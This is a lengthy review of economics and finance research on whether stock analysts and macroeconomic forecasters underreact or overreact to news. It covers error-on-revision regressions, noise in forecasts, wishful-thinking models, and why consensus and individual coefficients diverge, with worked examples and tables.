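Sudipta Basu and Stanimir Markov (2004) reran the test under this assumption, using a regression that minimizes absolute errors. They found little evidence of inefficiency, according to Abarbanell and Lehavy. In the ten-company example, adding the write-down changes the slope of a line fitted this way from +0.17 to +0.14, whereas it changes the ordinary regression slope from +0.19 to −0.90.

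Even if analysts forecast the median, their forecasts should be too high no more than half the time and too low no more than half the time, whatever news came before. In a rough check using Abarbanell and Lehavy's counts, reactions to earnings changes come close to meeting this standard: 52% of forecasts were too low after a rise in earnings, and 50% were too high after a fall. But after a company had beaten its previous forecast, 59% of new forecasts were too low, and after a miss, 54% were too high. Analysts therefore still tend to repeat their errors under this assumption, which fits Berger and Kaplan's finding that errors still repeated when they used medians.

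The new regression also does not show what analysts are trying to minimize. Abarbanell and Lehavy objected that too little is known about how firms reward accuracy to prefer one assumption about this over another, and that fitting the line differently does not explain why the large errors occur. An investor who values a share by its mean expected earnings would still have to correct a median forecast downwards.

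### Evidence of slow reactions to good news

Stevens and Williams (2004), in *Inefficiency in Earnings Forecasts*, analysed forecasts from a laboratory experiment in which participants received positive and negative information. The participants had no company managers to please, so a general human tendency to overreact to good news should have appeared in their forecasts too. They underreacted to both kinds of information, and the underreaction was generally greater for good news. Stevens and Williams concluded that ordinary errors of judgement were unlikely to explain the overreaction in analysts' forecasts, which leaves analysts' incentives or the statistical problems with the data as possible explanations. These tests use public news, so they don't address analysts' tendency to give too much weight to favourable private information.

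Analysts also seem slow to include good news in their forecasts for the current quarter. Research by Philip Berger, Charles Ham and Zachary Kaplan, described by the American Accounting Association, found that analysts revise these forecasts more often for bad news than for good. If analysts lower a forecast after bad news but don't raise it after good news, the company will often beat it by a little. This would produce the excess of small positive errors and help explain why so many companies beat the consensus.

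Optimism in short-term forecasts has also faded. Ciccone (2005) found in *Trends in analyst earnings forecast properties* that quarterly forecasts for profitable companies were pessimistic. Forecasts for loss-making companies had been optimistic, but by the end of the sample only about half were too high.

### What managers say and what analysts write

Analysts' longer-term forecasts still seem too high, and analysts may react differently to good and bad news in what managers say. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, Matera (2025) studied 35,203 earnings calls, in which managers present results to analysts and investors. For each call, Matera took the median of the forecasts that analysts issued in the following 15 days. The averages in the paper imply that these forecasts were too high by about 0.8% of the share price for earnings one year ahead and 1.8% for three years ahead.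 Matera removed the most extreme 5% of values at each end, so a few disastrous results probably don't fully explain the gap.

Matera then trained machine-learning models on each company's data and the wording of its call to predict both the change in earnings that analysts would forecast and the actual change. A language model rewrote each call to emphasize, for example, risk or optimism, while keeping the financial figures the same. The estimated effect of the wording is the difference between the predictions for the original and rewritten calls.

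When calls stressed uncertainty more, analysts' predicted forecasts fell by 0.09% of the share price and predicted earnings fell by 0.41%, or about 5 cents and 21 cents on a $50 share. More optimistic wording raised forecasts by 0.35% and earnings by 0.26%. Analysts therefore seem to react too little to warnings and too much to optimism, which resembles Easterwood and Nutt's result. The size of the gap for optimism is less certain because the paper reports exactly the same effect on earnings for optimistic and confident wording, which may be an error.

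No analyst read the rewritten calls, so the results depend on what the models learned from real calls. Companies whose managers talk a lot about risk may have problems that analysts underestimate for other reasons. The rewriting can also add information. In one of Matera's examples, it turned a cheerful sentence into a warning about raw material costs and weak demand in Europe, which a real analyst would be right to treat as news.

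Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about bad news. Lv used a language model to convert about 1.2 million analyst reports from 2000 to 2023 into numerical form and predicted each share's return over the next 12 months from the text. The reports with the highest predicted returns often came with downgrades, a negative tone and a fall in the share price. The predictions were also more useful after weak earnings surprises, when shares in the top tenth of predictions beat those in the bottom tenth by 7.52 percentage points over the following year, compared with 4.30 points after strong surprises. Lv concluded that analysts and investors overreact to near-term bad news, even when the analysts' own reports describe good long-term prospects.

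This mostly tests analysts' recommendations rather than their earnings forecasts. A downgrade is a judgement about whether a share is worth its price, and it can be too harsh even when the earnings forecast is too generous. Suppose a company has a bad quarter and its share price drops from $50 to $40. An analyst downgrades the share and cuts the earnings forecast from $2.00 to $1.90. The company then earns $1.80, but the share price recovers to $46. The forecast underreacted to the bad news and the share price overreacted, so Easterwood and Nutt's result and Lv's can both be true.

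Lv's evidence for overreaction is also indirect. The difference between 7.52 and 4.30 points shows that the text of the reports separates good shares from bad ones better after weak surprises, but it does not show that prices had generally fallen too far. "Weak" means below the month's median surprise, and since most large companies beat the consensus, that group probably includes many that did slightly better than expected. Lv also found that sorting shares by the tone of the reports alone earned no significant excess return. If investors regularly overreacted to gloomy reports, buying the shares they covered should have been profitable. Lv's result would conflict with the older pattern only if earnings came in above analysts' forecasts after bad news, and share returns cannot show whether they did.

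## Why do short-term forecasts seem to underreact and long-term ones to overreact?

Amir and Ganzach found that analysts' overreaction was strongest when the earnings report was furthest away. The forecasts they studied went no further than a year ahead. Researchers who have since compared forecasts for the coming year with forecasts for three or more years ahead usually find that analysts revise short-term forecasts too little and long-term forecasts too much. Most of this work uses the same regression, which the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko popularized with a 2015 study of inflation forecasts.

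### Letting the revision stand for the news

In the older tests, the researcher had to decide what counted as news, for instance last year's change in earnings. Analysts also react to things that no database records, such as a conversation with a manager. The error-on-revision regression avoids the problem by treating the analyst's own revision as a summary of all the news the analyst responded to. The researcher takes two forecasts of the same figure, made at different dates, and waits for the actual figure. Across many forecasts, the researcher then estimates

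forecast error = a + b × forecast revision

where the error is that of the new forecast and b is the error-on-revision coefficient. An efficient forecaster would have a b of zero, because the analyst already knew the revision when issuing the new forecast.

Suppose an analyst's old forecast is $1.00 and the news justifies $1.10. If the analyst raises it only to $1.08, the revision is 8 cents and the new forecast is on average 2 cents too low. Over many such forecasts, b is 2/8 = 0.25, which indicates underreaction. If the analyst raises it to $1.12, the revision is 12 cents and the new forecast is on average 2 cents too high, so b is −2/12 ≈ −0.17, which indicates overreaction.

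Bouchaud, Krüger and colleagues (2018), in *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*, connect b to a simple model of slow forecasters:

new forecast = (1 − λ) × justified forecast + λ × old forecast

Here λ is the weight that the analyst leaves on the outdated forecast. Rearranging the equation gives

justified forecast − new forecast = λ/(1 − λ) × (new forecast − old forecast)

so b equals λ/(1 − λ). The analyst who stopped at $1.08 has a λ of 0.2, and the one who went to $1.12 has a λ of −0.2. The calculation needs no assumption about how the company's earnings behave, but it does assume that analysts treat all news alike. If an analyst underreacts to earnings reports and overreacts to rumours, b combines the two and could be zero.

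### Next year's earnings and long-term growth

Bouchaud and colleagues took the median of the forecasts that analysts issued for each company within 45 days of its annual results. For earnings in 2012, for example, the revision was the change between the median in early 2011 and the median in early 2012. Across about 54,000 observations for fiscal years from 1989 to 2015, they found a coefficient of 0.165, which means that when the consensus rose by 10 cents, earnings came in another 1.65 cents higher on average. This implies a λ of 0.14 over a year, or about 0.6 over a quarter, close to the 0.55 that Coibion and Gorodnichenko had found for inflation forecasts.

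If analysts are slow to adjust, each revision should also be followed by a smaller one in the same direction. Bouchaud and colleagues found this pattern, with an estimated λ of 0.06. That estimate is less certain because it required forecasts three years ahead, which only about a third of the observations had.

They also estimated λ separately for 6,938 analysts. The average was 0.16, but more than a quarter of analysts had a negative λ, which would mean they overreacted. Since there were only about 23 observations per analyst, many of the negative values could be due to chance. Forecasts adjusted more slowly when the analyst covered more industries and when the company's earnings were volatile, which suggests limited attention is part of the cause.

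The best-known evidence for overreaction comes from analysts' long-term growth forecasts, which give the average annual earnings growth they expect over the next three to five years. Bordalo, Gennaioli, La Porta and Shleifer (2019), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, found that when analysts raised these forecasts, later growth tended to disappoint and the shares did badly. They explain this with diagnostic expectations, the idea that people overestimate the chance of outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. For example, a company that has grown fast for two years is more likely than most to become a giant, but it is still unlikely to, and analysts who focus on that possibility will forecast too much growth. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper ran the regression on both kinds of forecast and found that the short-term ones adjusted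 slowly and the long-term ones overreacted.

The two kinds of forecast may differ because analysts use different information for each. Ke (2024), in *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, matched earnings forecasts to the text of more than 1.1 million analyst reports and had a language model sort the facts in each report into topics. Ke estimated the part of each forecast revision that the text on each topic could predict, and regressed forecast errors on that part. In short-term forecasts, analysts underreacted to five of the six topics. In long-term forecasts, they overreacted to news about business operations, management and the wider economy, but hardly overreacted to news about profitability.

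Reports use fewer numbers for those three topics than for the others. Ke suggests that analysts overreact to stories because people remember stories better than statistics. Analysts pay more attention to profitability in short-term forecasts and more to other topics in long-term ones, so overreacting to stories would mostly affect the long-term forecasts.

### Could underreaction grow with the horizon?

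Raedy, Shane and Yang (2006), in *Horizon-Dependent Underreaction in Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, found instead that analysts underreacted more to earnings surprises and other information about earnings the further ahead they were forecasting. They argue that this can be rational because, after an analyst raises a forecast, the analyst's reputation suffers more if later news pushes investors' expectations back down than if it pushes them further up, even when the forecast is equally far off.

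Suppose the old forecast is $2.00 and the news justifies $2.10. Later news is equally likely to raise or lower that figure by 6 cents, and the analyst gives a squared error twice as much weight when the later news is bad. The best forecast is then $2.08. If the report is further away and later news could move the figure by 15 cents, the best forecast falls to $2.05. Forecasts that look too cautious would then be a way to avoid having to reverse a revision, and analysts would need to be more cautious when the report is further away.

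This result can be compatible with long-term overreaction because the two kinds of study measure news differently. Raedy and colleagues examined responses to information about earnings, whereas a forecast revision can reflect any kind of news. If a company beats the consensus and appoints a celebrated new chief executive, an analyst might raise the three-year forecast too little in response to the earnings and too much in response to the appointment. The error-on-revision coefficient would be negative if the overreaction was larger, while a test based on the earnings surprise would still find underreaction. Ke's result for profitability fits this explanation only partly, since the long-term coefficient for that topic was small but in the direction of overreaction.

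### The same analysts on earnings and capital spending

Long-term and short-term forecasts often come from different analysts, so differences between them could reflect who is forecasting. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, avoided this problem by comparing two short-term forecasts from the same analyst, one of a company's earnings and one of its capital spending (spending on things like factories and equipment). Many analysts forecast both. The main sample covers 2007 to 2025 and includes only analysts who issued both forecasts on the same day, for both one and two years ahead. It contains 16,687 pairs of forecasts by individual analysts and 8,758 company-years.

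They kept each analyst's first forecast after the annual results and before the next quarterly report. They divided earnings figures by the share price and capital spending by the value of the company's property and equipment, and removed extreme observations. The table gives the resulting coefficients and those from a larger sample that includes analysts who did not forecast both.

| Sample | Earnings, individual | Earnings, consensus | Capital spending, individual | Capital spending, consensus |
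|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same analysts, one year ahead | +0.058 | +0.107 | −0.072 | −0.025 |
| All analysts, one and two years ahead | +0.042 | +0.028 | −0.069 | −0.087 |
| All analysts, three or more years ahead | −0.110 | −0.294 | −0.105 | −0.329 |

In the first row, analysts underreacted when forecasting earnings and overreacted when forecasting capital spending. If an analyst raised an earnings forecast by 10 cents, earnings were on average about 0.6 cents above the new forecast. If an analyst raised a capital spending forecast by $100 million, the company spent on average about $7 million less than the new forecast. These mistakes are small, and revisions explained less than 2% of the variation in errors. The consensus coefficient for capital spending, −0.025, is only weakly significant, although it became −0.064 when the researchers compared each company with its own average.

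The coefficient for earnings used to be larger. When Banerjee and colleagues ran the regression on data from 1989 to 2015, they got 0.166, almost exactly what Bouchaud and colleagues had found. Analysts therefore seem to underreact less now than they did in the 1990s.

At three or more years ahead, all four coefficients are negative. The evidence for individual analysts is weaker than the table suggests, because there are only 13,380 long-term earnings observations, compared with 201,360 at shorter horizons. The earnings estimate of −0.110 has a standard error of 0.060, so it is only marginally significant. For capital spending, the difference between −0.069 and −0.105 is well within the margin of error. The consensus coefficients fall much more, and the fall is too large to attribute to chance.

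Analysts with more experience reacted more strongly, which made their earnings forecasts better and their capital spending forecasts worse. Banerjee and colleagues defined junior analysts as the fifth who had followed a company for the shortest time. Junior analysts underreacted more when forecasting earnings, with a coefficient of about 0.080 compared with 0.063 for the others, and overreacted less when forecasting capital spending, at about −0.044 compared with −0.078.

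### Believing what is pleasant

Banerjee and colleagues explain these results with a model of wishful thinking. Each analyst wants a forecast that is accurate but not too far from the consensus, and gets a payoff of

−(forecast − actual)² − ρ × (forecast − consensus)²

where ρ is positive and measures how much the analyst dislikes standing out. Analysts also like to feel well informed. The model therefore lets them choose how precise they believe their information is, and each analyst weighs the pleasure of expecting an accurate forecast against the loss from making a worse one. The parameter ψ is the weight on the real loss.

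A simple example without the consensus shows how the choice works. The analyst's old forecast is $1.00 and an equally precise new signal suggests $1.20, so the efficient forecast is $1.10. If squared errors are scaled so that the old forecast and the signal each have an expected squared error of 1, the efficient forecast has an expected squared error of 0.5.

If the analyst believes that the signal is three times as precise as it really is, the signal gets a weight of three quarters and the forecast becomes $1.15. The analyst then expects a squared error of 0.25, half of what it would be under the correct belief, while the true figure is 0.625, a quarter more than under the correct belief. The model's formula gives this belief when ψ is 1, so that the pleasure and the real loss count equally. The forecast is 5 cents too high after a revision of 15 cents, so the coefficient is −0.33. When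 ψ is 10, the analyst overestimates the signal's precision by only 11%, and the coefficient is about −0.05.

The wish to stay near the consensus instead makes analysts underreact. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and every analyst has a private signal like this one and judges its precision correctly. Each then gives the signal a weight of 0.4, although 0.5 would be most accurate. The forecast is $1.08 and the coefficient is +0.25. When real losses matter a lot, the wish to stay near the consensus has a larger effect than wishful thinking, and analysts underreact. Wishful thinking has the larger effect when real losses matter little, and analysts then overreact. In between, individual analysts overreact while their consensus underreacts, which the next section examines.

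Banerjee and colleagues argue that mistakes about earnings have serious consequences for analysts, because companies report earnings soon and clients check the forecasts. Capital spending takes longer to materialize and matters less to an analyst's career. They apply the same argument to long-term forecasts, which nobody can check for years, and to senior analysts, whom firms supervise less closely. Raedy and colleagues also base their model on the consequences of mistakes, but they assume that analysts are more cautious when the report is further away.

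No one has directly measured how much forecast errors hurt analysts, and earnings errors may not hurt them much, since the analysts Brown and colleagues surveyed ranked accuracy last among the influences on their pay. The model only requires that accuracy matter less for capital spending than for earnings. That could still be true, but the difference may be too small to turn underreaction into overreaction.

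The model also predicts that analysts will disagree more when mistakes have little consequence for them. Banerjee and colleagues found that forecasts three or more years ahead were almost twice as spread out as shorter-term ones for earnings, and about one and a half times as spread out for capital spending. This supports the model only weakly, since analysts would disagree more about the distant future anyway.

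Another of the model's predictions does not fit the long-term results. The model always gives a higher coefficient for the consensus than for individual analysts, because averaging removes the analysts' private errors. This holds in the main sample, but at three or more years the consensus coefficients are much lower than the individual ones (−0.294 against −0.110 for earnings). Some of the gap may arise because the consensus regressions compare each company with its own average, while the individual regressions compare each analyst with theirs. Comparing each company with its own average alone reduced the one-year consensus coefficient for earnings from 0.107 to 0.047.

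### Are some figures easier to overreact to?

Analysts might instead overreact more to capital spending because of its persistence, the degree to which unusual values tend to last. If a company's spending is $20 million above normal this year and its persistence is 0.6, the best forecast for next year is $12 million above normal. If the persistence is zero, the best forecast is the normal level.

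Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, tested how persistence affects forecasts in an experiment where they controlled all the information forecasters had. They recruited 207 people online and assigned each to a series of random numbers with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Participants saw 40 past values and then, for 40 rounds, forecast the next two values before seeing a new one. Accurate forecasts earned more money.

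The researchers measured how strongly participants' forecasts followed the latest value, which gives the persistence implied by those forecasts. When the true persistence was 1, the implied persistence was also about 1. When the true persistence was zero, the implied persistence was about 0.45, so after a number 20 above average, participants forecast about 9 above average for the next one, even though the latest number was no help in predicting it. Participants overreacted more when the series was less persistent. They also overreacted more at longer horizons, which the researchers studied with another 128 participants who forecast five rounds ahead.

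Afrouzi and colleagues attribute this to memory. People base their estimate of a series' long-run average partly on the latest value, because recalling older ones takes effort. That estimate matters more at longer horizons. With a persistence of 0.6, 60% of a value's distance from the average should remain after one round but only 8% after five, so a forecast five rounds ahead is almost entirely a guess at the average. Inexperience does not seem to explain the overreaction, because 204 engineering and computer science students at MIT overreacted too. Telling half of them what kind of process generated the numbers made no noticeable difference.

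The theory would explain Banerjee and colleagues' results if capital spending were less persistent than earnings. They tested a related prediction, that companies with less persistent capital spending have more negative error-on-revision coefficients. They estimated the persistence and the coefficient for each company and found no consistent relationship between them.

This counts against the memory theory, but not decisively. The test included companies with as few as 12 observations, so both estimates for a company could be far off, and such errors tend to hide a relationship. It also compared capital spending across companies, which does not directly explain why the same analyst treats spending and earnings differently. Afrouzi and colleagues did find the predicted pattern in analysts' sales forecasts. Most companies had positive coefficients, but the coefficients were lower where sales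 were less persistent.

### Economic forecasts from 89 countries

The same horizon pattern appears in forecasts of whole economies. *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish, 2025) uses surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, going back to 1989 for the largest economies. The surveys cover GDP growth, inflation, consumption and investment, with one forecast for each year up to five years ahead and one for the average of years six to ten. Only the average forecast across forecasters was available. The paper puts all the figures on a common scale so that countries with extreme inflation do not dominate, and excludes outcomes from 2020 onwards.

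| Years ahead | Coefficient on the revision |
|---|---|
| 0 (current year) | +0.16 |
| 1 | +0.04 |
| 2 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −0.06 |
| 4 | −0.08 |
| 5 | −0.10 |
| 6–10 (average) | −0.21 |

The coefficient is positive for the current year, close to zero for the next and negative from the second year on. It falls with the horizon in both advanced and emerging economies, and still does after excluding every forecast whose period included the 2008 financial crisis. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from one database, one crisis or the particular incentives of stock analysts.

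Halperin and Mazlish also included the level of the previous forecast in the regression. At every horizon, unusually high forecasts turned out too high and unusually low ones too low. This was true even for the current year, for which revisions were too small. Suppose forecasters normally expect growth of 2% and now expect 4% because of a boom. If they receive good news, they may raise the forecast by too little, even though 4% was too high to begin with. Similarly, De Bondt and Thaler tested whether forecasts were too extreme, while Mendenhall tested whether analysts had updated enough.

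To check whether forecasters could have used these patterns at the time, Halperin and Mazlish corrected each forecast with coefficients estimated only from earlier data. The corrections reduced squared errors by 2% for the current year, 11% for the next year and 22% for years six to ten. So forecasters could have predicted part of the error in their long-term forecasts.

### How noise can look like overreaction

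A negative coefficient can come from noise in forecasts as well as from overreaction to news. De Silva and Thesmar (2024), in *Noise in Expectations*, point out that forecasts contain noise, meaning variation unrelated to anything that helps predict earnings. Two analysts with the same information may choose different numbers, and one analyst may choose a different number on a different day. If long-term forecasts contain more noise than short-term ones, the coefficient can go from positive to negative even if analysts respond to news the same way at both horizons.

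The new forecast appears on both sides of the regression, so a hunch creates a negative relationship between the revision and the error even if the analyst judged the news correctly. If a hunch adds 4 cents to the forecast, the revision is 4 cents higher and the error (actual earnings minus the forecast) is 4 cents lower.

Suppose news justifies revisions with a variance of 1, and analysts make exactly those revisions apart from independent noise with a variance of 0.25 in both the old and the new forecast. The observed revision is

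justified revision + new noise − old noise

which has a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. The forecast error is

news that arrives later − new noise

The forecast error and the revision share only the new noise, which enters them with opposite signs, so their covariance is −0.25 and the coefficient is −0.25/1.5 = −0.17. The analyst who raised the forecast to $1.12 when the news justified $1.10 had the same coefficient, but here nobody has overreacted.

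The next table repeats the calculation with different amounts of noise. In the last column, analysts also underreact, by an amount that would produce Bouchaud and colleagues' coefficient of 0.165 if there were no noise.

| Variance of the noise in each forecast | Coefficient if analysts read news correctly | Coefficient if analysts underreact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | +0.17 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
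| 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.17 |

If short-term forecasts looked like those in the second row and long-term forecasts like those in the last row, a researcher would report underreaction at short horizons and overreaction at long ones, even though the analysts would be underreacting equally at both.

Noise seems to grow with the horizon. An earlier version of the paper, de Silva and Thesmar (2021), compared the consensus for US companies with forecasts by statistical models that used only company accounts and share-price data, for earnings announced from 1990 to 2020. The table gives squared errors as a percentage of average squared earnings.

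| Years ahead | Analysts | Last year's earnings repeated | Best statistical model | Best model that also uses analysts' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| 3 | 42.4 | 35.1 | 25.1 | 24.3 |

Analysts easily beat the models one year ahead, but at two and three years they did worse than someone who simply repeated last year's figure. De Silva and Thesmar split the gap between analysts and the models into three parts:

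analysts' squared error − model's squared error = bias + noise − information advantage

The bias is the part of analysts' errors that public data could have predicted, and the information advantage is the value of what analysts know beyond those data. At one year, the information advantage outweighed the bias and the noise. At three years, the bias was more than twice as large as the information advantage, and the noise was one and a half times as large. The exact split is uncertain. The 2021 version found the same information advantage at every horizon, while the 2024 version found that it decays rapidly. Both found that noise grows with the horizon.

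Noise could also explain why coefficients are lower for less persistent series. If an unusual year is a poor guide to the next one, news justifies only small revisions, so the same amount of noise has a larger effect on the coefficient. Afrouzi and colleagues knew of this problem and considered the coefficient an inadequate measure of bias. Their experiment instead looked at how strongly forecasts followed the latest number, a measure that random noise doesn't distort.

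### How much of the pattern is left?

The evidence of underreaction in one-year earnings forecasts holds up against this objection. Noise pushes the coefficient down, so the true underreaction is probably larger than the estimates of 0.058 to 0.165. But it may not be a mistake. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) argues that forecasters who see only a noisy signal of what they are predicting can reduce their average error by deliberately responding less to it, just as statisticians shrink an unreliable estimate towards a default value. Their forecasts would then appear to underreact, even though a stronger response would make them less accurate.

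Whether noise could explain the apparent overreaction of long-term forecasts depends on how much noise it would take. In the example above, noise with a variance of only 0.14, about a seventh of the variance of the justified revisions, would produce Banerjee and colleagues' individual coefficient of −0.110 for long-term earnings. A variance of 0.08 would produce their −0.072 for capital spending. These amounts are modest, and analysts might well choose capital spending forecasts with less care. Noise would also cause the greater spread of long-term forecasts, which Banerjee and colleagues interpret as wishful thinking. They compare their model with several other theories but don't consider noise in the forecasts themselves.

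The consensus coefficients are harder to explain this way. A coefficient of −0.294 would require a noise variance of 0.71, even though averaging several analysts' forecasts should cancel much of their noise. Averaging may not cancel much here, because the long-term sample has only about 1.5 individual observations for each consensus observation. De Silva and Thesmar also found that noise in the consensus shrinks as more analysts cover a company but never disappears, so analysts seem to share some of it.

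Halperin and Mazlish tested the objection on their own survey data. If noise caused the pattern, forecasters should disagree more at longer horizons, but they disagreed, if anything, less. Noise is therefore an unlikely explanation for the economic forecasts, unless forecasters share it, for example because they all follow the same fashionable opinion. The corrections Halperin and Mazlish applied did make the forecasts more accurate, but this is weaker evidence against noise, because scaling back a noisy forecast also makes it more accurate. Their test doesn't rule out noise for stock analysts, whose forecasts do spread out at longer horizons.

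Ke's method filters out some noise because it uses only the part of a revision that the report's text predicts. A spreadsheet error, for example, wouldn't affect the text. But an analyst in an unusually optimistic mood may write a cheerful report as well as a high forecast, and the method would then count the mood as a reaction to news.

The share returns that Bordalo and colleagues studied are also harder to attribute to noise. If analysts' long-term growth forecasts moved at random and investors ignored those movements, shares would not tend to do badly after upward revisions. Their poor returns suggest that investors, like analysts, had become too optimistic about these companies. The experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues is the cleanest evidence that overreaction itself grows with the horizon, but its participants predicted random numbers a few rounds ahead, with no company to analyse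 or clients to please.

Some of the long-term overreaction is therefore probably real, but the coefficients cannot show how much. De Silva and Thesmar estimate that bias was larger than noise at three years, which leaves room for overreaction. But that bias includes general optimism as well as misreaction, and they note that their method cannot establish whether analysts overreact.

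## How can individual forecasters overreact while their average underreacts?

The error-on-revision regression can give opposite results for the same set of forecasts. Revisions usually look too small when researchers use the average forecast, while many look too large when they use each forecaster's own revisions. The difference is clearest in surveys of economic forecasters, but the explanation also applies to stock analysts.

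### Opposite results from one survey

Every quarter, about 40 professional forecasters send the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia their predictions for US growth, inflation, interest rates and other figures, up to a year ahead. The bank publishes each forecaster's numbers under an ID code instead of a name.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's 2010 working paper, *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used this survey's average forecasts of inflation from 1969 to 2010 and found a coefficient of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. When the average forecast rose by 0.1 percentage points, inflation was on average another 0.12 points above the new forecast. The published version, from 2015, covered 13 economic variables, with an average coefficient of about 0.7.

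Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on both the average and the individual forecasts. They used 22 series of forecasts from the Philadelphia survey and Blue Chip, a survey of roughly 40 named financial institutions. The series run up to 2016, and some start in 1968. The table gives some of the coefficients for the Philadelphia survey's forecasts three quarters ahead.

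| Variable | Consensus | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | +0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | +0.71 | −0.16 |
| Consumer prices | +0.29 | −0.19 |
| GDP price index | +1.41 | +0.18 |
| Unemployment | +0.82 | +0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | +0.60 | +0.27 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |

The consensus coefficient was positive for 17 of the 22 series, but only nine of those estimates were significant at the 5% level. The individual coefficient was negative for 14, of which only eight were significant. The reversal did not appear in every series. Individuals underreacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates, and even the consensus seemed to overreact when forecasting federal spending.

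### Why averaging changes the answer

Suppose analysts' old forecast for a company is $1.00, and the company will earn either $1.10 or $0.90, with equal probability. Each analyst gets a private signal that is equally likely to be 10 cents too high or 10 cents too low. The signal is as precise as the old forecast, so its efficient weight is 0.5. The table compares analysts who use that weight with analysts who use 0.6.

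| Actual earnings | Signal | Forecast, weight 0.5 | Error | Forecast, weight 0.6 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | $1.20 | $1.10 | 0 | $1.12 | −2 cents |
| $1.10 | $1.00 | $1.00 | +10 cents | $1.00 | +10 cents |
| **$1.10** | **Consensus** | **$1.05** | **+5 cents** | **$1.06** | **+4 cents** |
| $0.90 | $1.00 | $1.00 | −10 cents | $1.00 | −10 cents |
| $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.90 | 0 | $0.88 | +2 cents |
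| **$0.90** | **Consensus** | **$0.95** | **−5 cents** | **$0.94** | **−4 cents** |

With the efficient weight, an analyst's own revision does not predict the error that follows. Those who moved by 10 cents were right, and those who did not move were equally likely to be too high or too low, so the individual coefficient is zero. But the consensus moves by 5 cents and always ends up 5 cents short, so its coefficient is 1. With a weight of 0.6, every analyst overreacts, which gives an individual coefficient of −0.17, but the consensus still underreacts, with a coefficient of 4/6 = 0.67.

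To see this for any weight, let x be the difference between actual earnings and the old forecast, and let e be the noise in one analyst's signal. Both have a variance of 1. An analyst who gives the signal a weight of w has

revision = w(x + e)

error = (1 − w)x − we

The covariance of the two is w(1 − w) − w², and the variance of the revision is 2w². Dividing one by the other gives

individual coefficient = (1 − 2w)/(2w)

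When many analysts have independent noise, their e's average out to zero. The consensus revision is then wx and its error is (1 − w)x, so

consensus coefficient = (1 − w)/w

| Weight on the signal | Individual coefficient | Consensus coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.25 | +1.50 |
| 0.5 (efficient) | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.17 | +0.67 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1.2 | −0.58 | −0.17 |

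The average underreacts because averaging removes the noise in analysts' signals but not the caution that the noise justified. An analyst with one unreliable signal should revise only halfway toward it. Someone who saw all the signals would know almost exactly what the company will earn and should revise nearly the whole way. The consensus moves only halfway because nobody has seen all the signals. A positive consensus coefficient therefore doesn't show that any forecaster made a mistake.

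Public information weakens the effect, because noise that everyone shares does not average out. Suppose the analysts also see a public figure as precise as their private signals, and weight all their information correctly. The individual coefficient stays at zero, but the consensus coefficient falls from 1 to 0.2. This may be why the consensus coefficient for ten-year Treasury rates is about zero. Bordalo and colleagues point out that every forecaster can see market prices, so forecasters share more information about these rates than about most economic figures.

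### Are forecasters slow, or do they know different things?

Coibion and Gorodnichenko showed that two kinds of rational forecaster would produce the same consensus coefficient. If forecasters update only occasionally, a coefficient of 1.23 implies that they do so every six or seven months on average. If they update all the time from noisy signals, it implies that they give new information a weight of about 0.45.

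The survey evidence favours noisy signals over occasional updating as the reason the average underreacts. Bordalo and colleagues report that only about 5% of forecasters left their forecast of the GDP price index unchanged in an average quarter. Forecasters also disagreed about direction. In 78% of quarters, fewer than 80% of them revised this forecast the same way. If occasional updating were the cause, the coefficient should also be about the same for every variable, because forecasters would update all their forecasts at once. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that it varied, partly with how persistent and noisy each variable was.

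They also considered whether forecasters know the right number but approach it gradually because clients want a consistent story. Consumers and financial markets have no such clients, yet their inflation expectations showed a similar pattern, which is evidence against this explanation. Bordalo and colleagues' results are further evidence against it, because a forecaster who deliberately moves too slowly would have a positive coefficient, and most of the individual coefficients they estimated were negative.

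Noisy signals alone can't produce negative individual coefficients either. Bordalo and colleagues attribute the negative coefficients to diagnostic expectations, as in the study of long-term growth forecasts. They estimate that forecasters react about 50% more strongly to news than they should. In the example, this would raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.75, giving coefficients of −0.33 for individuals and +0.33 for the consensus.

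The other leading explanation is that forecasters are overconfident and think their private information is more precise than it is. Unlike the first explanation, overconfidence cannot make the consensus overreact, because even a forecaster who believes a signal is perfect gives it a weight of only 1. The consensus can overreact only if forecasters exaggerate the news itself, as they may do for federal spending and companies' long-term growth. Neither theory explains why individuals underreacted to news about short-term interest rates, although Bordalo and colleagues found overreaction there too when they allowed for short-term trends that later reverse.

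Noise in the forecasts could also make the individual coefficients negative, as it can for long-term earnings. Bordalo and colleagues checked this by predicting the error for one quarter from the revision for a different quarter, and the coefficients stayed strongly negative. This test removes the effect of typing errors and rounding, but it would not remove the effect of a gloomy mood that lowered a forecaster's numbers for every quarter.

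### Splitting news into public and private

Forecasters with diagnostic expectations exaggerate all news, so they should overreact to official figures as well as to their own research. Overconfident forecasters should overreact to their own research but neglect official figures.

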